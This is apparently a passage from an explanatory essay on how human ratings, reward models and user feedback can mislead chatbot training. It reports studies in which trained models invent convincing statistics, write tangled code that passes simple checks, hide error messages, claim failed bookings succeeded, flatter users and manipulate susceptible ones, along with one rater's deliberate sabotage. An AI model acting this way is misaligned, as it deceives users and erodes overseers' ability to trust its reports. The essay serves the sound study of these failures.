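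The test was also easier for methods that give weight to objections, because lower toxicity counted as success. Ghafouri and colleagues' filter, which deletes ratings, would also make verdicts on harm stricter. So a developer who wanted stricter verdicts could defend either approach, even though one treats inconsistent raters as noise and the other treats every rating as information. To find out which is right about people's values, researchers would have to check whether the lone objectors still objected when they saw the same answer again. This study can't be used to check that, because each participant rated only five answers.

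### Raters who use AI or choose the worst answer

All these explanations assume that raters did the rating themselves and tried to do it properly. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 22 September 2026) reports exceptions. Companies that supply OpenAI with contractors forbid them to use AI for their work and have dismissed several for doing so. One dismissed contractor told Cox that they had "needed a little boost" and got no joy from the work. Another said that people used AI "all the time".

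A contractor who had worked for various AI companies described sometimes choosing the worst answers on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times choosing at random without paying attention.

This is good evidence that both things happen, but we can infer very little from it about how often. Cox spoke to four contractors, all anonymous, and only one described sabotage. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Nobody has published how many of them supervisors checked or caught, and people who get caught may also differ from those who don't. Supervisors aren't allowed to use AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable, so they look for clues such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. They will miss some cases and perhaps accuse some innocent people.

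A few saboteurs wouldn't change the results much where most raters agree. If 90% of honest raters prefer an answer and 5% of all raters reverse their choices, the share choosing it falls only to 86%. Widespread use of AI by raters would matter more, because many contractors might use the same chatbot and make the same mistakes. Their ratings would also look unusually good, because they would tend to agree with each other and stay the same when an item was repeated. A developer who rewarded consistency might therefore promote these contractors. A repetition test would also miss someone who always picked the worst answer.

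### Telling the explanations apart

A developer therefore needs several tests. The table shows what each would tend to find if a rater had chosen A.

| Why the rater chose A | Same comparison a week later | A reworded question | The rater's written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake | Often switches to B. | Often switches to B. | Mentions something that isn't in the answer, or doesn't fit the choice. |
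| Values that favour encouragement | Chooses A again. | Chooses A again. | Accepts that the plan has a flaw, but thinks encouragement matters more. |
| A different understanding of "helpful" | Chooses A again. | May switch when the wording says which kind of help to judge. | Uses "helpful" to mean supportive. |
| No opinion | Chooses at random. | Chooses at random. | Is vague, or would suit either answer. |

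A constructed preference would usually be in between, changing with the wording or with whatever the rater had in mind that day. A rater who misunderstood the facts, as with the reactor, could also give the same rating again until somebody explained them.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their answer. In their example, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater before a developer judges that rater's consistency, so the method wouldn't work for people who rate only a few answers. Rewording an item takes more skill than repeating it, because the new version has to mean the same thing. For example, a rater can reasonably answer yes to "Is this answer accurate?" and no to "Is this answer accurate and complete?"

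Raters' written reasons are the best way to find differences in their understanding. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had three people re-judge 160 pairs of answers from Anthropic's ratings and explain their choices. The three could also say that both answers were good or both bad. The researchers had grouped the pairs by how many of eight leading reward models agreed with the original rating.

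When all eight reward models and at least two of the three people disagreed with the original rating, the researchers attributed the disagreement to a plain mistake by the original rater in 64% of cases. For example, one user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the rater preferred the answer that suggested board games.

When the three people disagreed with each other, by contrast, mistakes explained only 2% of cases. In 29%, they had used different criteria for a good answer. In 37%, they had the same criteria but different thresholds, such as how much detail was enough. Another 28% were matters of taste, such as what to do on holiday. If these proportions hold more widely, a developer who treats disagreement as error will usually be wrong. The sample was small, though, and the researchers decided which category each case belonged to.

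The explanations don't always show whether people disagree about values or about words. A rater with a higher threshold for harm might hold a considered moral view, or might just understand the scale differently. People can also make up a reason afterwards for a choice they made at random, and a contractor who has a chatbot pick the answer can have it write the explanation too. For important projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they reach their judgements. An interviewer could ask the rater who preferred A what they thought "helpful" meant, whether they had noticed the rent clause, and whether they would choose differently if the savings were their own.

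## What happens to a source when a system is trained on it

Suppose a developer has repeated the questions, interviewed the raters and obtained ratings that are a good record of what people value. A reward model trained on those ratings predicts new ones well. A chatbot trained to score highly on that reward model can still give worse advice, because training changes the chatbot's answers and the developer has tested the reward model only on the kind of answers the chatbot gave before.

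### Why an accurate measure can be a bad target

A vocabulary test is a good measure of how much French a pupil knows until the pupil sees the word list. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes several ways it can affect a reward model.

One reason a high score can overstate an answer's quality is luck. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary equally. Some answers score highly because they are good, and others because the error happened to favour them. An answer that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points better than average. A developer who selects high-scoring answers still gets an improvement, though a smaller one than the scores suggest, so simple random error can't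 explain why training would make a chatbot worse.

That can happen when a reward model learns a rule that holds for ordinary answers but fails for unusual ones. If longer answers tended to be better in the raters' comparisons, the reward model may reward length, and training then pushes the chatbot towards answers far longer than any the raters saw. Gao and colleagues think this explains most of the decline in their experiments. Training can also exaggerate features, such as eloquence, that raise the score without improving the answer. Finally, a capable enough system might actively manipulate the reward model, though Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this.

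### How the penalty for drifting works

Developers usually limit these effects by penalising the policy for drifting away from where it started. Training then tries to make this as large as possible:

average score − *b* × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting one. To calculate it, take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old probability, and average the results over the answers the new policy gives. If nothing has changed, the drift is zero. The number *b* sets how much drift costs. (It is not the *b* of the noisy-choice formula, which measured how reliably people choose.) Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give the policy that does best by this standard, in slightly different notation:

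P(*y*) = P₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*) / Σ P₀(*y*′) × exp(*r*(*y*′)/*b*)

P₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting policy gives answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) is the answer's score. The formula multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the score, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

In the savings example, a reward model that matches a 60–40 split among raters scores Answer A 0.41 higher than Answer B. If the starting policy gives the two equally often, the odds of A after training are exp(0.41/*b*) to 1. At *b* = 1, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time, as often as raters chose it. At *b* = 0.1, it gives A about 98% of the time, and the candid answer that 40% of raters preferred appears only about 2% of the time. The reward model is accurate in both cases, and the difference comes from the weaker penalty.

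Suppose there is an Answer D, which repeats its praise of the café for three pages. The starting policy writes it once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 2 points above A. At *b* = 1, the best policy gives D about nine times in a million, so the mistake is harmless. At *b* = 0.1, the best policy gives D 99.9% of the time. A developer who tested the reward model on 100,000 of the starting policy's answers would have a 90% chance of never seeing D.

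Real training doesn't always reach this optimum. A policy can't learn from an answer it never produces, so it might not find D directly. It could still reach D in steps if one page of praise scores a little higher than a paragraph, and two pages a little higher than one. The drift gives some warning, since it is about 0.02 when A rises to 60%, 0.6 when A rises to 98%, and nearly 14 when D takes over.

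### Overoptimisation in experiments

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know how good the answers really are at every stage of training, which would take a great many human ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one with the higher score as preferred. They used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a chatbot against each one.

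They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In both, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n*, the improvement in the gold score followed a simple curve:

improvement = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the drift, and α and β are numbers that depend on the reward model. The improvement is greatest at *d* = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that value, after which the answers are worse than before optimisation. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the formula has the logarithm of *d* inside the brackets instead of *d*, so the decline is more gradual.

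Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences hardly better than chance. Larger chatbots gained less from the training but didn't overoptimise more. The penalty for drifting worked like stopping training early, because it halted the chatbot at some point on the curve but didn't improve the curve. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

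The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment could not detect its errors. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They measured the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. A chatbot in use also has a gap between the labels and what people want, which they did not measure.

The problem also occurs when developers skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve with methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's verdicts as the standard. Correcting for answer length, an obvious possible cause, didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

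Aouad and colleagues studied how the safe amount of drift depends on the number of comparisons. Their gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, which judged up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these judgements, then found the highest gold score each could achieve before overoptimisation set in.

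The gain at this peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it followed that rule exactly, collecting 300,000 comparisons instead of 600 would raise the best possible gain by only about 40%. The trend also appeared when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels, though the fit was looser. The logarithm without the square root fitted some results about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the fact that growth is slow.

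Their theory also implies that the drift a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data adds about 0.7. A developer who buys twice as many ratings and then allows twice as much drift is therefore likely to overshoot. This is useful for setting the penalty, but the evidence comes from choosing among answers that an unchanged model had already written. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual training for later work.

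They cite two other remedies, pessimism and ensembles. Pessimism marks an answer down when the reward model's score is uncertain. With an ensemble, a developer trains several reward models and gives an answer a high reward only if their scores agree. Both should help with Answer D, because a reward model has little basis for scoring an answer unlike any in its training data, and separate models would probably err on it in different ways. Neither would help if raters had overlooked the rent clause, since every reward model in the ensemble would have learned from the same oversight.

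### When training makes raters worse judges

An obvious safeguard is to show the trained chatbot's answers to people again. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would notice if the answers had become more persuasive but no better.

The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models in the usual way. They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, who judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

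After the models were trained, people approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. People also became worse at judging the answers.

| Task | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
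| Reading, with a general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained models had learned to invent convincing statistics, keep their arguments consistent and write tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people ran. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether answers were correct, the answers improved and misled people much less, so the flawed reward was probably the cause.

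The models were small, the time limits were tight, and for programming the researchers had to invent a reward based on whether the program passed the two simplest tests. But a developer's staff also have limited time, and Wen and colleagues warn that spot checks may miss this problem for the same reason the raters did. A technique that examines a model's internal activity had detected deliberately planted faults almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on these errors.

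The researchers could detect the damage only because each question had a known right answer, unlike questions about how frank to be.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically why this happens when raters can't see everything the system did. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide any error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to the user, an honest failure 0 and a hidden failure −1, because it is harder to fix. A rater who sees a clean log thinks there is a 70% chance that the installation worked and a 30% chance that it failed silently. The rater therefore values the clean log at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6.7 and a visible error at 0. When an installation fails, the rater sincerely prefers the hidden failure to the honest one, and training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

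Lang and colleagues show that RLHF favours whatever looks best given what the rater believes. Under their assumptions, if the resulting policy isn't truly the best one, it must have at least one of two faults. It may make its work look better than it is (*deceptive inflation*), or it may sacrifice real performance to make a good impression (*overjustification*), as when an assistant fills the screen with logs to prove that it did its job. A chatbot has an opportunity for deceptive inflation when it tells the café user that it has checked the lease and the user can't see what it read.

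If raters knew exactly how often the assistant hid errors, they would trust clean logs less and the problem would disappear, but they can't know this while the assistant's policy is still changing. A developer who knows what raters couldn't see, and what they assumed about it, can sometimes correct for the resulting errors afterwards. Lang and colleagues prove that in other cases, even with that knowledge, several different sets of values would fit the raters' choices equally well.

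The more direct remedy is to help raters notice more. Wen and colleagues list several proposals, such as having a second model criticise the answer, having two models debate it, generating tests for a program and splitting a long task into parts. They note that researchers had rarely tried these methods on errors as subtle and misleading as the ones their models produced. For the café plan, a critic that pointed to the rent clause would probably help a lot. It would help less with tone, because raters can still enjoy flattery when they have read the whole lease.

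### When users supply the reward

Users can't see everything either, and unlike paid raters they have personal reasons to like certain answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model became sycophantic in April 2025 after the company made users' reactions part of the reward.

OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that combined several changes. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Others improved the use of memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined model also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the evaluation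 and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, so a user who asked about the café plan that weekend might well have got something like Answer A. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

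OpenAI says that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can favour agreeable answers. Its earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI has also said that it will block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. Because it changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

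The New York Times reported a more commercial explanation, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. According to that summary, the version that became the update won its trial because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was sycophantic, but managers approved it to favour engagement. OpenAI's own account doesn't mention return rates, but it lists usage patterns among the things the company measures in such trials, so the two accounts are compatible.

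OpenAI's trial was a weak check on the new reward because one of the things it measured was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just been trained on. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in the trial for the same reason it did well in training.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious use of the same kind of data at Meta. It covers 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. Trained annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and Meta trained its main reward model on those rankings. It also trained models to predict what users would do next, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

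In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up agreed closely with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. That looks like a good reason to train on them. Nie and colleagues nevertheless concluded that they were unsuitable for direct optimisation, for four reasons:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the prediction model favoured long answers over asking what the user meant.
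- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the model learned to reward flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and making images. The model could therefore predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation, without assessing the answer.
- The model relied too much on how pleased the user had seemed earlier, and too little on the latest answer.

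In the savings example, the first two would both favour A over a chatbot that began by asking what the lease says.

Meta kept the two predictions in a smaller role, where they helped rank candidate answers that the model generated as training examples. This still rewards whatever users react to, but it chooses only among answers the model already gives, so flaws in the signal distort training much less.

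The twelfth version shows that the main reward model had weak points too. On prompts from users, the reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, above the usual range of 50–65%. On prompts from Meta's internal testing, the figure was 43.7%. When Meta released the version, the number of people engaging hardly changed and the amount they engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, which is sensible but based mostly on one failure.

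In its trials, Meta also used engagement as the final test of every version. If a version had made people talk to the characters for longer than they would have wanted on reflection, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive self, Meta would have counted it as a success.

### Learning which users to flatter

A system can earn more thumbs-up without flattering every user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that had already been taught to behave safely and trained it on feedback from simulated users. A language model played the users in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

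Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the model's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all. This case resembles Lang and colleagues' hidden error message. When simulated users were tempted by drugs or violence and welcomed encouragement, the model learned to encourage them.

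Few real users would reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background and manipulated them while giving the others appropriate advice. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

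Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples during training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did not reduce the harmful behaviour much. Having another language model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The main weakness of this study is that the researchers wrote the susceptibility into the simulation. They described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which gave the model clear clues, and they admit that some of the other feedback was unrealistic. The results show that this kind of training can find a small group of exploitable users if their messages reveal their susceptibility, but not how many such users exist or how reliably a chatbot could identify them.

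### Which sources degrade, and how soon it shows

Training a system on ratings makes a high score a less reliable sign that an output is good. The ratings themselves don't change, and neither does older text, such as a letter from 1950. Usage data and new text have an additional problem, because the trained system helps produce the next batch of data.

| Source | How training undermines it | When a developer might notice |
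|---|---|---|
| Reward-model scores | The policy moves towards answers that the model overrates. | During the training run, if people rate new answers as it goes along. |
| Ratings | Answers become better at persuading raters who lack time or information. | When someone with more of both checks them. |
| Usage data | The system learns what pleases users at the time, and users may come to expect it. | Within days if it affects everybody, and perhaps never if it affects a few. |
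| Text | Writing by earlier models enters the next model's training data. | Over years. |
| Choices and practices | People act on advice from chatbots. | Over years, and with many other possible causes. |

A reward model can go out of date quickly. At Meta, one trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons, but on only 57.2% of the next batch, from October, which is not much better than chance. A model also trained on later batches reached 74.2% on comparisons from late December. The product and the prompts also changed over those months, so training may have caused only part of the drop.

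OpenAI noticed its mistake in three days because the flattery was blatant and reached a very large number of people. If the update had flattered only users who seemed lonely, the overall figures might have looked excellent for months.

Conduct and text from before chatbots can't be affected by this feedback loop, but that doesn't make them safe to optimise. A reward model built from nineteenth-century letters of advice would have its own equivalent of Answer D, an odd imitation of those letters that scores higher than any real one.

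### Keeping one source back as a check

A developer could keep one source out of training and use it only to test the result, so that the policy has no chance to adapt to that source's errors. Meta's internal prompts worked roughly like this when they gave a very different result from the users' prompts. OpenAI's expert testers were also a check of this kind, but the company overruled them even though they were right.

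Several of the failures above happened even though the developer or researchers had a check. The people in Wen and colleagues' experiment had no part in training the models they judged, but the models still misled them because their judgements had the same weaknesses as those behind the reward. Williams and colleagues' tests for sycophancy and toxicity were separate from the training but mostly measured the wrong thing. A source held back from training is therefore useful as a check only if its errors differ from those of the source used in training. Ratings from people with the full lease and an hour to read it would be a better check on quick ratings than another thousand quick ratings.

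A held-back test can also become a target. If a developer trains 20 versions of a chatbot and releases the one that scores best on the test, that is best-of-*n* with *n* = 20, and some of the winner's lead will be luck. Doing this for every release gradually selects for whatever the test overrates. The developer can reduce the problem by using the test only to reject versions that do badly, and by collecting new judgements each time.

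A developer can't train on the data it holds back for testing, but Aouad and colleagues' results suggest that the loss may be small. If the best possible gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a developer who holds back half of 300,000 comparisons gives up about 3% of that gain. But because the held-back comparisons would come from the same raters, testing on them would reveal a policy that exploits the reward model but not one that exploits the raters. To detect the second kind, the developer has to hold back a different kind of evidence, such as what users say a year later, which may be scarce.

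None of these studies compared the sources under the same conditions. To do so, researchers could train four copies of one chatbot, each on a different record: paid raters' comparisons, users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, users' replies, and people's judgements after seeing how the advice turned out. A fifth copy would train on all four records. The researchers would stop each copy at the same five levels of drift and score it on every record, including those it hadn't trained on. At the highest levels of drift, they should use informed volunteers rather than ordinary users, since some copies might become manipulative.

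They would also need a panel that never contributes to training. Its members would judge 200 answers from each copy at each level, with all the relevant documents and an hour for each answer. That makes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, which a large developer could easily afford. Half of the questions would have a checkable flaw, like the rent clause, and the rest would be about how an adviser ought to treat someone.

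Holding a source back would give good warning if a copy's scores on the records it hadn't trained on began to fall no later than the panel's verdict did. If those scores kept rising while the panel's verdict fell, the records would all be missing a problem that the panel had detected, and the developer would need a more careful check. If the copy trained on all four gave better advice than the others at every level, the case for holding anything back would be much weaker.

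The panel could be misled too. The researchers could estimate how often it misses factual flaws by planting some and counting how many it finds. They couldn't do this for the other half of the questions, such as how hard to press a user who has dreamed of opening a café for years, because they would have no known flaws to plant.
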